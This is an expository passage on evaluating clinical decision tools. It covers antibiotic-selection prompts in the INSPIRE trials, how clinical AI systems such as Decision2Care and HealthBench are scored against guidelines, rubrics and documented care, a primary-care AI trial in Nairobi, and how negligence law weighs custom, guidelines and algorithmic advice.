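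In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024) used the records of 304,584 UTI patients from 140 hospitals of HCA Healthcare, an American hospital company, to estimate each patient's risk of a multidrug-resistant infection. Their models repeatedly split patients into groups with different risks. The researchers considered more than 50 variables, including a history of resistant bacteria, earlier antibiotic use and how common resistance was at the hospital.

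If a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug and the patient's estimated risk was below 10%, a prompt suggested a standard-spectrum drug and let the doctor replace the order with one click. An expert panel had recommended the 10% threshold. Which risk the model estimated depended on the drug ordered. For cefepime, which doctors use against *Pseudomonas* bacteria, it was the risk of a *Pseudomonas* infection. Doctors could override the prompt. There was no corresponding warning when a doctor ordered a standard-spectrum drug for a high-risk patient, which means the panel and the developers had designed the system only to reduce overuse.

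The UTI trial randomised 59 hospitals and covered 127,403 adults outside intensive care, with 71,991 in an 18-month baseline period and 55,412 in a 15-month intervention period that began in April 2019. Thirty hospitals continued their usual efforts to improve antibiotic use. The other 29 added the prompts, along with further education and feedback on prescribing. The researchers counted the days of extended-spectrum treatment during patients' first three days in hospital.

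| Extended-spectrum days per 1,000 patient days | Baseline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with prompts | 392 | 326 |
| Usual practice | 431 | 446 |

Extended-spectrum treatment fell by 17.4% (95% confidence interval 11.2% to 23.2%) relative to usual practice. In a parallel trial for pneumonia in the same hospitals, the reduction was 28.4%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Stewardship prompts to improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia* (2024).

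The safety results are reassuring but do not rule out a small amount of harm. About 4% of UTI patients in each group moved to intensive care, and about 10% had to switch to a broader drug. The hazard ratio for transfer to intensive care was 0.98, and its interval of 0.85 to 1.12 is compatible with about five additional transfers per 1,000 patients. The main analysis left out anyone transferred within the first two days, when a badly chosen antibiotic might first do damage. Gohil and colleagues got nearly identical results when they included patients transferred on the second day.

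Patients with UTIs stayed slightly longer in the prompt hospitals than in the others, 6.5 days against 6.3. *INSPIRE Trial Improving Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024) reports 7.1 days against 6.8 for pneumonia. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the prompt hospitals had more Covid-19 patients, which could account for part of the longer stays.

### What the model contributed

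The trial tested prompts, education and feedback together, so it can't show how much the risk estimates contributed. Doctors saw a prompt for only 2,592 patients and switched to a standard drug for 267 of them, about one in ten. The larger change came before any prompt appeared, when doctors in the prompt hospitals chose an extended-spectrum drug for 13.3% of patients, compared with 18.8% in the other hospitals. They may have learned to anticipate the prompt's advice, or the education and feedback may have persuaded them. Gohil and colleagues believe the prompt played the main part, partly because the teaching was tied to it.

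The model classified more than 94% of patients as low-risk, and fewer than 6% of those turned out to have multidrug-resistant bacteria. A poster advising standard drugs for everyone without a history of resistance might have given similar advice in most cases, but it would probably have persuaded fewer doctors. Many doctors who order a broad drug already know that resistance is rare but worry that their patient is the exception. An individual estimate addresses that worry, and the hospital also recorded the estimate in the patient's chart.

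Gohil and colleagues wonder whether the 10% threshold was too cautious, since the IDSA guideline allows TMP-SMX up to a local resistance rate of 20%. They add that a higher threshold would have changed little because nearly all patients were already below 10%. In a hospital where resistance is common, many more patients would fall between 10% and 20%, and the panel's choice of threshold would affect their treatment.

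Publishing the number still has an advantage over leaving the decision to each doctor, because anyone who thinks 10% is wrong can argue for another figure and calculate how many patients it would affect. Doctors differ in how much risk they tolerate and rarely write it down. The panel's recommendation is expert judgement, as in Watson for Oncology, but it is one visible number instead of preferences spread over hundreds of training cases. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, draw on prescribers to estimate how useful each treatment would be. Prescribers know the clinical consequences well, but some of the harm from overuse falls on people who are not their patients.

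The INSPIRE team has since extended the approach to other infections. *INSPIRE Trial* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for abdominal infections in 92 hospitals, and a parallel trial covered skin and soft tissue infections. An analysis of all four trials found that the prompts reduced extended-spectrum treatment throughout the hospital stay, according to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (2026) uses the same trials to examine patients with cancer. These patients are a demanding test of a single threshold for all patients, because an ineffective first drug can be more dangerous for someone with a weak immune system.

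### Decisions without a laboratory check

The approach works for antibiotics because the bacteria are already resistant or not before the doctor prescribes anything, whereas survival in septic shock depends on the treatment itself. A panel could still write a threshold for septic shock, such as starting vasopressin if it raises predicted survival by at least two percentage points, but confounding could make the prediction wrong. In the pneumonia example, a clear threshold did not protect the patients with asthma either.

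The same difficulty arises with UTIs when researchers measure recovery. *Use of Machine Learning to Assess the Management of Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection*, a later study by Kanjilal, Sontag and colleagues, examined what happened to patients after treatment. It covered 57,585 infections from 2012 to 2021, and doctors treated 37% of them with fluoroquinolones (ContagionLive, 2025). Patients who received these drugs came back slightly more often than those who received first-line drugs. This surprised the researchers because fluoroquinolones should work at least as well.

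First-line drugs may work better in practice than laboratory results suggest, or doctors may have given fluoroquinolones to women they expected to do badly. The study used methods designed to adjust for such differences, but laboratory reports cannot confirm that the adjustment was complete. The researchers concluded that the IDSA guideline remains sound for most patients, which is consistent with the small gap between the guideline and the 2020 algorithm.

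Some diagnoses are closer to the antibiotic case. Whether a patient has a clot in the lung doesn't depend on the treatment that follows, so a panel could set a risk threshold for scanning. But only patients whom doctors scanned have a result, a problem that also affects bail decisions. A hospital could reduce this problem by scanning a random sample of low-risk patients, if the radiation and cost were acceptable, and checking how many clots the rule would miss.

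Cancer researchers can sometimes create a laboratory check by implanting a patient's tumour in mice and testing several drugs on it, as Boominathan and colleagues mention. This takes two to eight months, so the result usually arrives too late for that patient's first treatment, but it could train a model for later ones. Developers would still have to show that a drug that shrinks the tumour in a mouse also helps the patient.

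## Clinical language models: guidelines, rubrics and documented care compared

A urine culture can show whether an antibiotic would have worked, but most treatment decisions have no such test. Developers of clinical language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read a patient's notes, therefore compare the models' advice with a written standard. This may be a guideline, a rubric (a list of points a good answer should contain) or the record of what clinicians did. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored one system's treatment orders against all three and got very different results.

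### One system, three scores

The system, Decision2Care, reads a patient's record as text but does not generate text. At each step, a decision model receives the findings so far and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option. A separate program then applies simple rules, such as ordering a test if its probability reaches 0.5. On 546 emergency admissions for 12 diseases at the Boston hospital whose records also trained the AI Clinician, Decision2Care reached the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of cases on average. In the same study, MIRA-v2, an agent that works in text, reached 86.1% to 91.7% with three different language models.

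After the diagnosis, Decision2Care considers 42 categories of medication and 100 groups of procedures. It then picks specific drugs and doses and checks them against the patient's allergies and kidney function. One patient with appendicitis was allergic to the antibiotic cefaclor. The system first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, but the allergy check flagged ceftriaxone and then its replacement, cefazolin. The third choice, metronidazole with ciprofloxacin, passed.

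| Standard | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2, three models | Documented first-day care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments indicated by the rubric that were ordered | 97.0% | 81.5–95.1% | No overall score |
| Drug decisions judged to follow the guideline | 88.2% | 58.7–79.7% | 81.4% |
| Agreement with the drug classes actually given (F1, 0 to 100) | 40.3 | 34.7–40.2 | 100 by definition |

Bao and colleagues extended an earlier benchmark's rubric with items from guidelines. The rubric lists the treatments each disease calls for, 1,024 in total for the 437 patients in the comparison.

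For the second row, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether a patient's orders followed a guideline in each category, such as antibiotics or pain relief. It received the guideline text, the patient's diagnosis and the full list of orders, with no sign of whether the orders came from a computer or the hospital. This part covered 355 patients with seven of the diseases.

The F1 score in the third row combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the system's drug classes that the hospital also gave, and recall is the share of the hospital's drug classes that the system also ordered:

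F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the hospital gave nine classes of drug, the system ordered seven, and three appear on both lists. Precision is 3/7 (43%), recall is 3/9 (33%), and F1 is 37.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. This example is close to the average patient in the study, for whom the system ordered 6.9 classes and the hospital gave 8.9.

The score depends heavily on which drugs are grouped together. Heparin and enoxaparin are closely related, and doctors use either one to prevent blood clots in hospital patients. Counting the two as one class for this purpose raised Decision2Care's F1 from 40.3 to 50.7. That change is larger than any difference between the systems under the original classes.

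A low F1 does not show whether the system or the hospital made the better choice. The system may have missed drugs for a patient's other illnesses, or doctors may have given unnecessary drugs. The choice of tests also differed from the record. For patients with appendicitis, Decision2Care requested only 17% of the blood tests on record, but in 98% of its runs it obtained a scan that the guideline uses for diagnosis, and it almost always reached the right diagnosis. The other blood tests may still have been useful, for example to prepare a patient for surgery.

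### Antibiotics for appendicitis

Decision2Care's lead over the hospital on guideline adherence comes mostly from antibiotic orders for appendicitis. The judge found that 97.2% of the system's orders followed the guideline, compared with 66.0% of the hospital's. Patients with appendicitis make up 41% of the sample, and antibiotics are one of the two categories scored for them, so this difference of 31.2 points contributes about 0.41 × 0.5 × 31.2 = 6.4 points to the overall gap of 6.8.

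Only one of the other 15 categories, antibiotics in pancreatitis, also differed significantly from documented care (100% against 66.0%). The remaining differences roughly cancel out, so the study gives little reason to think the system generally follows guidelines better than doctors do.

The hospital's low figure for appendicitis has at least two causes. Documented care scored 84.7% on the rubric, which requires only that the patient received an antibiotic. About 15% of patients therefore had no antibiotic in the records used, and roughly another 19% had one that the judge did not accept, perhaps because the guideline recommends a different drug or combination.

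Some patients with no recorded antibiotic may have received one. Bao and colleagues counted first-day prescriptions and drugs dispensed in the emergency department. An antibiotic that an anaesthetist gave in the operating theatre might not appear in those data, nor would one that a doctor started the next morning. The records do show pain relief for every patient with appendicitis, so they were not generally incomplete. An auditor would have to read the charts of the patients without a recorded antibiotic to determine how many received none.

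### Limits of the comparison

The researchers scored treatment only for patients whom all the systems had diagnosed correctly, as in the earlier benchmarks. This separates the choice of treatment from the diagnosis, but it leaves out patients who may have received the wrong treatment because they were misdiagnosed. For cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, Decision2Care ordered antibiotics for 97.8% of the correctly diagnosed patients, against 93.3% in documented care. Among all 129 patients with the disease, it ordered them for 80.6%, against 86.7% in documented care. Only three of the 21 patients with pneumonia were included in the treatment comparison.

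The rubric penalises omissions but not unnecessary treatment, so a system that ordered everything would score 100%. In appendicitis, for example, the researchers counted surgery as indicated only for the 134 of 145 patients on whom the hospital had performed it. Decision2Care selected surgery for every patient it diagnosed with appendicitis and scored 100% on this item. The operations it chose for the other 11 patients did not count against it. Across all diseases, 57% of the procedures it requested did not match any that the hospital had recorded for that patient.

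The rubric also conflicts with a guideline in at least one place. It treats antibiotics as indicated for every patient with diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, although the American guideline allows doctors to treat selected mild cases without them. A system that correctly withheld antibiotics under the guideline would lose points on the rubric. Bao and colleagues kept this item to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

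The judge's verdicts depend on the texts it received, which for diverticulitis and pulmonary embolism were the investigators' own summaries of the guidelines. Some results also suggest a problem with the test. The judge found that nutrition in pancreatitis followed the guideline for 12.8% of patients under documented care and for 5.5% to 13.2% under the four computer systems. A likely explanation for such low rates among both doctors and systems is that a list of drug orders doesn't reliably show how patients were fed.

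The system may also have had information that the doctors lacked on the first day. In one case, it was given a CT report from the day after a gallbladder operation, written after the first-day care that the researchers compared with the system's orders. The system coded the bleeding described in the report. The researchers counted this as an error because the recorded diagnosis was cholecystitis, the reason for the operation.

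Nobody knows whether patients would have done better with Decision2Care's orders, because the researchers used old records. They call for prospective studies to find out. The high rubric score shows that the system rarely omits standard treatments for a disease it has recognised. This is useful, but the score doesn't measure most of what can go wrong.

### What the decision model learned from

Decision2Care's main decision model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, is probably not a learned system in the same sense as OrderRex or the AI Clinician. The founder's launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an independent review of the early evidence, reports that the architecture, training data and reward are not public.

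According to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), TypeSafe produces Jev's training data itself, and its chief executive told TechCrunch that all of it is synthetic. If so, Jev did not learn directly from patients' records. It may still have learned from them indirectly, because text written by another model reflects some of what that model learned. Without access to the data, outsiders can't tell whether Jev's preferences come from guidelines, textbooks or descriptions of ordinary practice.

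Documented care affects the system more clearly through its list of options. Once Decision2Care has identified the type of drug a patient needs, it selects from combinations that doctors at the Boston hospital had ordered on patients' first day. It therefore could not choose a better treatment that no doctor there had ordered.

Kaul and Khurshid surveyed the training data of medical models released since 2023 and found that the large ones learn from publications, guidelines, exam questions and often clinical notes. To their knowledge, only small models trained solely on health records had learned from treatments together with the patients' outcomes. They contrast this with doctors, who spend years in residency seeing the consequences of treatment.

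OrderRex had no guidelines in its training data, so its agreement with them was evidence about the hospital's habits. A language model, by contrast, was probably trained on the guidelines or texts based on them. A high guideline score then shows that the model can recall a recommendation and apply it to a patient, but it is not independent evidence that the recommendation is right.

### Rubrics written by physicians

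Decision2Care's rubric contains a few treatments per disease. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, scores written answers with much more detailed rubrics. It contains 5,000 health conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all (Arora, Wei and colleagues, *HealthBench*, 2025).

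Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the total for those criteria divided by the highest possible total. In an invented example, a man describes chest pain that spreads to his arm.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about or mentions aspirin allergy before suggesting aspirin | +5 | No | Yes |
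| Uses language he can understand | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests driving himself to hospital if the ambulance is slow | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 15/20 = 75% | 12/20 = 60% |

The points make the physicians' priorities explicit, so another physician can object that eight points is too small a penalty for advising a man with a possible heart attack to drive. Users of Watson for Oncology had no comparable way to see how its experts had weighed different considerations.

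But adding up points lets good features compensate for dangerous ones. Answer B scores 60% despite its dangerous suggestion, and a harmless answer that met fewer positive criteria could score lower. The safety engineers in York would have treated the suggestion as a hazard to rule out, however good the rest of the answer was. A hospital choosing a model should look at how often its answers meet the most serious negative criteria, as well as at its average score.

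A rubric can also reward only what the physicians who wrote it thought of, so a model that flags a rare drug interaction none of them considered earns no points for it. The automated grader adds another source of error, though Arora and colleagues found that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That result supports using the grader in place of a physician to mark answers, but it does not show that the criteria are correct.

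OpenAI's HealthBench Professional applies the approach to health professionals' work, using a smaller set of 525 conversations. The source of the physicians' criteria matters more as the questions get closer to real treatment decisions.

### The case against guidelines as ground truth

Kaul and Khurshid argue that rubrics like these are less independent of guidelines than they appear. They trace about 86% of the clinical criteria to guidelines and similar texts. If they are right, a model that does well on both a rubric and a guideline test has largely passed the same test twice. Decision2Care's two highest scores have the same problem, because its researchers added guideline items to the rubric.

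They also object to treating agreement between clinicians as proof that a criterion is accurate, since two clinicians who approve it may have learned it from the same source. Concordance had the same weakness in the Watson studies, but there it was used to judge answers, and here it is used to judge the criteria for grading them.

More broadly, they criticise guidelines for being coarse. A guideline summarises many patients in one recommendation, which often hides the uncertainty behind it and the differences between patients. In one of their examples, an answer that followed the guideline missed a drug side effect that a physician had recognised. A benchmark based on the guideline would have marked the worse answer as correct.

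A benchmark of this kind may therefore rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a guideline's recommendation is best for 90 of 100 patients and wrong for the other ten. Model X always follows it. Model Y correctly departs from it for eight of those ten, but also departs from it for two patients who should have had the recommended treatment.

| | Matches the guideline | Gives the best treatment |
|---|---|---|
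| Model X | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Model Y | 90 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

Model X makes no mistakes when judged by the guideline, and Model Y makes ten. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that when human opinion is the standard, it is hard to build a model that exceeds the best human expert, or to recognize one. They compare this with medicine before the 1990s, when doctors relied heavily on individual experts and trials often measured laboratory values instead of whether patients lived longer.

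### What can be said for guidelines

The table depends on knowing which treatment was best for each patient. In practice, that knowledge would have to come from outcomes, which are confounded in health records. Estimates based on them can be as implausible as the AI Clinician's. A researcher who used such estimates to grade Model Y's departures from a guideline could easily count harmful ones as discoveries.

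Randomised trials avoid this problem, and Kaul and Khurshid want developers to use trial results alongside health records. But trials cover few of the decisions doctors make, even in cardiology. A benchmark limited to questions with good trial evidence would be more trustworthy than HealthBench but much narrower. For those questions, a good guideline usually gives the same answer as the trials.

Guidelines also have practical advantages whether or not they are right. Anyone can read one, find the studies behind a recommendation and argue that the panel misread them. The sepsis panel, for example, published how certain it was of the evidence. If a model departs from the guideline because of patterns in its training data, a doctor has nothing comparable to examine, and no panel is responsible for the advice.

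Hospitals may also refuse to use a system that often contradicts the guidelines their staff are expected to follow, partly because a court may consult those guidelines if a patient is harmed. Developers therefore have good reason to measure conformity, even if they fully accept Kaul and Khurshid's view of its value as evidence. Conformity also matters for safety, because a model that can't follow a guideline on request is unlikely to be safe when it departs from one.

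Kaul and Khurshid are right that a mismatch with a guideline should not automatically count as an error. The strength of the recommendation can help decide which mismatches should. A benchmark could count a departure as an error where the guideline makes a strong recommendation based on high-certainty evidence, such as the advice against starch solutions in sepsis. Where the panel only suggests a treatment, reviewers could ask the model for its reasons and check whether they apply to the patient. Neither HealthBench's points nor Decision2Care's adherence score distinguishes strong recommendations from suggestions in this way.

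### Deciding what a guideline requires

Even people who accept a guideline as the standard must decide what it requires for a given patient. Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) studied this for non-small cell lung cancer in *CancerGUIDE*. They decided against using the treatments patients had received as the reference, because those also reflect patients' preferences, drug availability, hospital protocols and the doctor's experience.

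Thirteen oncologists read the notes of 121 patients and traced each patient's path through the National Comprehensive Cancer Network guideline. The guideline works like a decision tree, where each answer about the patient leads to another question or, finally, to a treatment. The work took more than 130 hours, or over an hour per patient. At that rate, one oncologist working full time would need about six months to label 1,000 patients.

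The researchers compared a language model's answers with the oncologists' in two ways. Treatment match is only whether both chose the same treatment, while path overlap is how many steps their two paths share. The two measures can give different results. A model may misread the stage of a tumour and still recommend the right drug because both branches of the tree lead to it. For another patient, it may follow every step correctly except the last.

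An oncologist's choice of path is a judgement, and other experts may disagree with it. Notes can be ambiguous about whether a tumour has spread or whether a patient is fit enough for surgery. Trained reviewers in the Australian survey of care agreed only moderately on when much simpler indicators applied. When a model and an oncologist choose different paths, a second oncologist might side with either, so a score based on a single annotator can't separate the model's errors from disagreements between experts.

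Because expert labels are expensive, Unell and colleagues tested whether models could supply substitutes. In one method, a model writes an invented patient's notes to fit a chosen path through the guideline, then tries to recover the path from the notes. The researchers kept the case if the model succeeded, or if it chose the original path over its own answer when shown both. In another method, a model reads real notes several times, and its answer becomes the label if it is consistent enough across readings.

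The best substitutes ranked models much as the oncologists' labels did, with a correlation of 0.88. Their estimates of a model's score were typically off by about 8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to choose which models to put through an expensive test, but not to certify one. Both methods also tend to keep the cases that are easy for models. A model that misreads the same phrase in the notes every time will give consistent answers even though they are wrong.

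Unell and colleagues also used consistency and some expert labels to predict whether an individual answer was correct, with an average AUROC of 0.804. A hospital could use such a score to send doubtful cases to an oncologist first, though some wrong answers would still score high. The classifier predicts only whether an answer follows the guideline, so an answer that correctly applies a bad recommendation could also score high.

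### AI Consult in Nairobi

Benchmarks don't show what happens when clinicians use a language model with patients. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested this with OpenAI. Their tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during a visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician made the final decision.

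*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. To count errors, 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits and rated the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment. The reference standard was therefore the reviewers' judgement, based on what the clinicians had written down. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

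This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the tool changed what clinicians recorded for real patients. Part of the improvement could still be in documentation rather than care. AI Consult reacted to gaps in the notes, so clinicians may have learned to write down symptoms or reasons that they previously considered but left out. A reviewer who sees only the notes would count this as better care. Changes in prescriptions are harder to explain by better documentation, because a different drug in the record normally means a different drug for the patient.

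The researchers also asked patients afterwards how they were doing. In the AI Consult group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large reduction in errors may barely change this figure. If the true difference were half a percentage point, a trial would need roughly 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if it assigned whole clinics instead of patients.

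A smaller trial could focus on patients for whom an error matters most, such as young children with suspected pneumonia, and count hospital admissions and deaths. Until such a trial has results, the Nairobi study supports the claim that the tool helps clinicians do what other physicians consider right, but it remains uncertain whether their patients recover more often.

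## Negligence law: custom against reasonable care

The physicians who reviewed the Nairobi visits read a clinician's notes and judged whether the care was good enough. Expert witnesses do much the same when a patient sues for negligence. The patient must show that the clinician fell below the legal standard of care and that this caused an injury. Through most of the twentieth century, legal scholars agreed that American courts based this standard on custom, meaning what doctors usually do.

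A system that imitates documented care recommends what doctors usually do. Judges have sometimes held people negligent for doing what everyone else in their trade or profession did, so a doctor who follows the system's advice could still be found negligent.

### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. A radio forecast had predicted stronger winds, and four other tows had already taken shelter. The two tugs missed the forecast because their only receivers, the masters' own, did not work. According to the opinion in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had done what most of the trade did.

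Judge Learned Hand rejected this argument in 1932. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must make the final decision about what care is required. A receiver cost little, worked fairly reliably and gave the tugs warnings they could not get any other way.

Lawyers quote this passage as the classic statement against custom, but it went further than the case required. Hand added that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since only some tugs had them. He therefore only had to side with the more careful owners, not condemn a practice everyone shared.

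### An eye test for patients under 40

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found a customary medical practice negligent. Barbara Helling had seen the same ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. One of them first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32. By then glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, had destroyed essentially all her peripheral vision.

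Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests before the age of 40. One of the doctors put the rate of glaucoma at about one in 25,000 among younger people, compared with 2 to 3% among older people. The trial jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court reversed and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, so the question of negligence would not go back to a jury. It reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, while the damage from missing the disease was severe.

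The majority gave little weight to what routine testing would involve. Doctors would have to test 25,000 young patients to find one with glaucoma. If 2% (an invented figure) of healthy patients had a high reading, about 500 of them would need further examinations for each case found. Routine testing may still be worthwhile, but the court did not do this calculation. It heard from a patient whose disease the doctors had missed, but not from any of the thousands who would have gained nothing from a test.

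Justice Utter agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning. He wrote that the doctors had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed, so the ruling came close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even when they are not at fault. On his account, the court was deciding who should bear the loss rather than how ophthalmologists should practise.

The court called the case unique, but its principle lasted in Washington. The state later passed a law on the standard of care, and in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the court held that reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's usual practice. According to LexPlug's summary of *Harris v. Groth*, the court gave weight to the wording of another statute, which refers to a "reasonably prudent" provider instead of an average practitioner.

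### England: a responsible body of opinion

English courts start from professional opinion. Under the rule from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a "responsible body of medical men" accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree. That body can be a minority, so if 80% of specialists prefer one treatment and 20% another, a doctor may be able to defend either.

The percentages in a medical record therefore can't show whether *Bolam* protects a treatment. If 20% of patients of a certain type received a drug, the data would look the same whether their doctors were specialists with good reasons for choosing it or had overlooked the usual drug.

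Critics objected that *Bolam* let the profession judge itself. The House of Lords, then the highest court, responded in *Bolitho* (1997), a case about a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties. A doctor had not come when a nurse called, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into the boy's windpipe. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge need not accept an opinion merely because experts sincerely hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits.

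This gives judges a power they should rarely need. As quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson contrasted "some cases", in which nobody can show the judge that the opinion is reasonable or responsible, with "the vast majority". In *Bolitho* itself, all five judges found the defence experts' opinion logical and the doctor won, according to Timms' *Clinical Negligence*, a law firm's account.

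### The American restatement of 2024

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes restatements, which set out legal rules that courts may adopt. In 2024, its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5, quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), defines reasonable care as the "care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances.

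Doctors can regard a treatment as competent even if they don't usually choose it. Suppose 70% of doctors prescribe an antibiotic for ten days out of habit, but nearly all would call a five-day course competent. A doctor who prescribes five days has departed from custom but has probably met section 5. In machine-learning terms, the restatement moves the reference standard from documented care towards expert judgement.

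Lawyers disagree about how far the legal standard moves away from custom. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, describe a shift from custom to a more patient-centred idea of reasonable care, under which juries can sometimes override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards. Mark Hall, who helped draft the restatement, holds in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) that the *T.J. Hooper* principle does not fully apply to professionals. He quotes a related comment, also approved by the institute, that if professionals agree on how to do something, a jury may not "second-guess that determination".

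The two accounts are compatible when doctors' habits lag behind their own views, as with the ten-day course. They conflict in a case like *Helling*, where the experts on both sides agreed on what the profession required. Under Hall's account, the ophthalmologists would probably have won.

State courts will decide which reading prevails. According to the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), a news item about the article by Aaron and colleagues, the drafts members approved are the institute's official position until it publishes the final text. Aaron and colleagues expect states to adopt the rules at different times and to varying degrees, and warn that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

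### Why following a guideline can protect a doctor

Under section 6(b) of the restatement, evidence that a doctor complied with a relevant and authoritative guideline may be sufficient for a finding that the doctor met an acceptable standard. Evidence that the doctor departed from such a guideline is not sufficient by itself for a finding of negligence.

Hall explains the difference with an example about breast screening. A government-appointed task force advises that women at ordinary risk need a mammogram no more often than every two years. A doctor follows this advice, and a patient learns that she has advanced cancer 20 months after her last scan. She sues, and her expert testifies that annual scans are better. The doctor can rely on the guideline to get the case to a jury without calling a rebuttal expert, but the jury may still find for the patient.

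In a variation on the example, the patient has no expert and relies on the American Cancer Society's guideline, which Hall describes as recommending annual scans. Her case fails because the guideline does not show that screening every two years is incompetent.

More than one treatment may be acceptable for a patient. A good guideline that recommends a treatment is evidence that the treatment is acceptable, so a doctor who chose it has evidence in their favour. If the doctor chose a different treatment, the guideline may not be evidence either way about whether that treatment is also acceptable. Hall adds that guidelines often describe ideal care and not the minimum, and that the patient has the burden of proving negligence. The surveys of adherence support his caution. If every departure from a guideline counted as substandard care, roughly 45% of the decisions in the broad surveys would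 be substandard.

This reasoning is weaker for a guideline that advises against a treatment. When the sepsis panel recommends against starch solutions, it excludes a treatment from A rather than naming one acceptable choice among several. Giving starch anyway seems much better evidence of negligence than screening every two years instead of annually, though under the restatement the patient would normally still need an expert.

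Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that section 6(b) lets doctors use guidelines in their defence but doesn't let patients use them to prove negligence. They also doubt that guidelines deserve this legal status. They cite a count of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 organisations, and complain of conflicting advice and conflicts of interest. They argue that some guidelines are attempts to tilt lawsuits in favour of defendants.

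Hall replies that a guideline must be authoritative to qualify and that patients can still challenge it with their own experts. He also accepts that courts may reject self-serving guidelines. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, a federal court distrusted guidelines because their authors had moved from "disinterested scientific inquiry" into litigation policy.

Section 6(b) has little support in precedent. In Hall's main example, *Arpin v. United States*, an expert claimed that a supervising physician must personally re-examine every patient a trainee has seen. Judge Posner rejected the claim because Medicare's payment rules did not require re-examination. The court still found negligence on another ground, and Stewart and Peck dismiss the discussion as a passing comment. The case for section 6(b) therefore depends mainly on the argument about acceptable alternatives, which is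 sound as long as judges check the quality of the guideline.

The rule has a drawback for developers who ground a system's answers in guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid warn that such reasoning can be "merely defensible rather than accurate". They make a similar point about drug labels, which some benchmarks use as a source of correct answers. Several courts have held that a label does not set the standard of care, and in some fields 30 to 80% of prescriptions are for uses the label does not cover.

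### Following or rejecting a learned recommendation

These legal rules concern human practice and written guidelines, so applying them to a learned system's advice involves some guesswork. The vasopressin rule from the OVISS study is a useful test case because it usually recommends starting the drug earlier than doctors do. Suppose a doctor follows or rejects the advice to start early, and the patient comes to harm.

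| Legal standard | Doctor starts early, as advised | Doctor waits, as most do |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | At risk, because most doctors wait | Protected |
| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* | Protected if responsible doctors support an early start for logical reasons | Protected if the reasons for waiting are logical |
| Section 5 of the restatement | Depends on whether similar doctors regard an early start as competent | Probably protected |

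The software's recommendation is unlikely to be a defence on its own under any of these standards. A program is not a body of medical opinion. An expert witness would struggle to satisfy *Bolitho* if their only reason for an early start was that the system recommended it, and would do better by explaining the trial evidence and why it applied to this patient. The treating doctor needs the same explanation, which is a practical reason for systems to show the evidence behind their recommendations.

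A guideline can protect a doctor who follows unusual advice. The algorithm for urinary tract infections often recommended a first-line antibiotic where clinicians had chosen a stronger one. If the first-line drug fails, the doctor can cite the guideline that recommends it without having to defend the algorithm. Doctors are most exposed to liability when they follow a learned recommendation that departs from both custom and guidelines, which is also where a system trained on outcomes might reveal something new.

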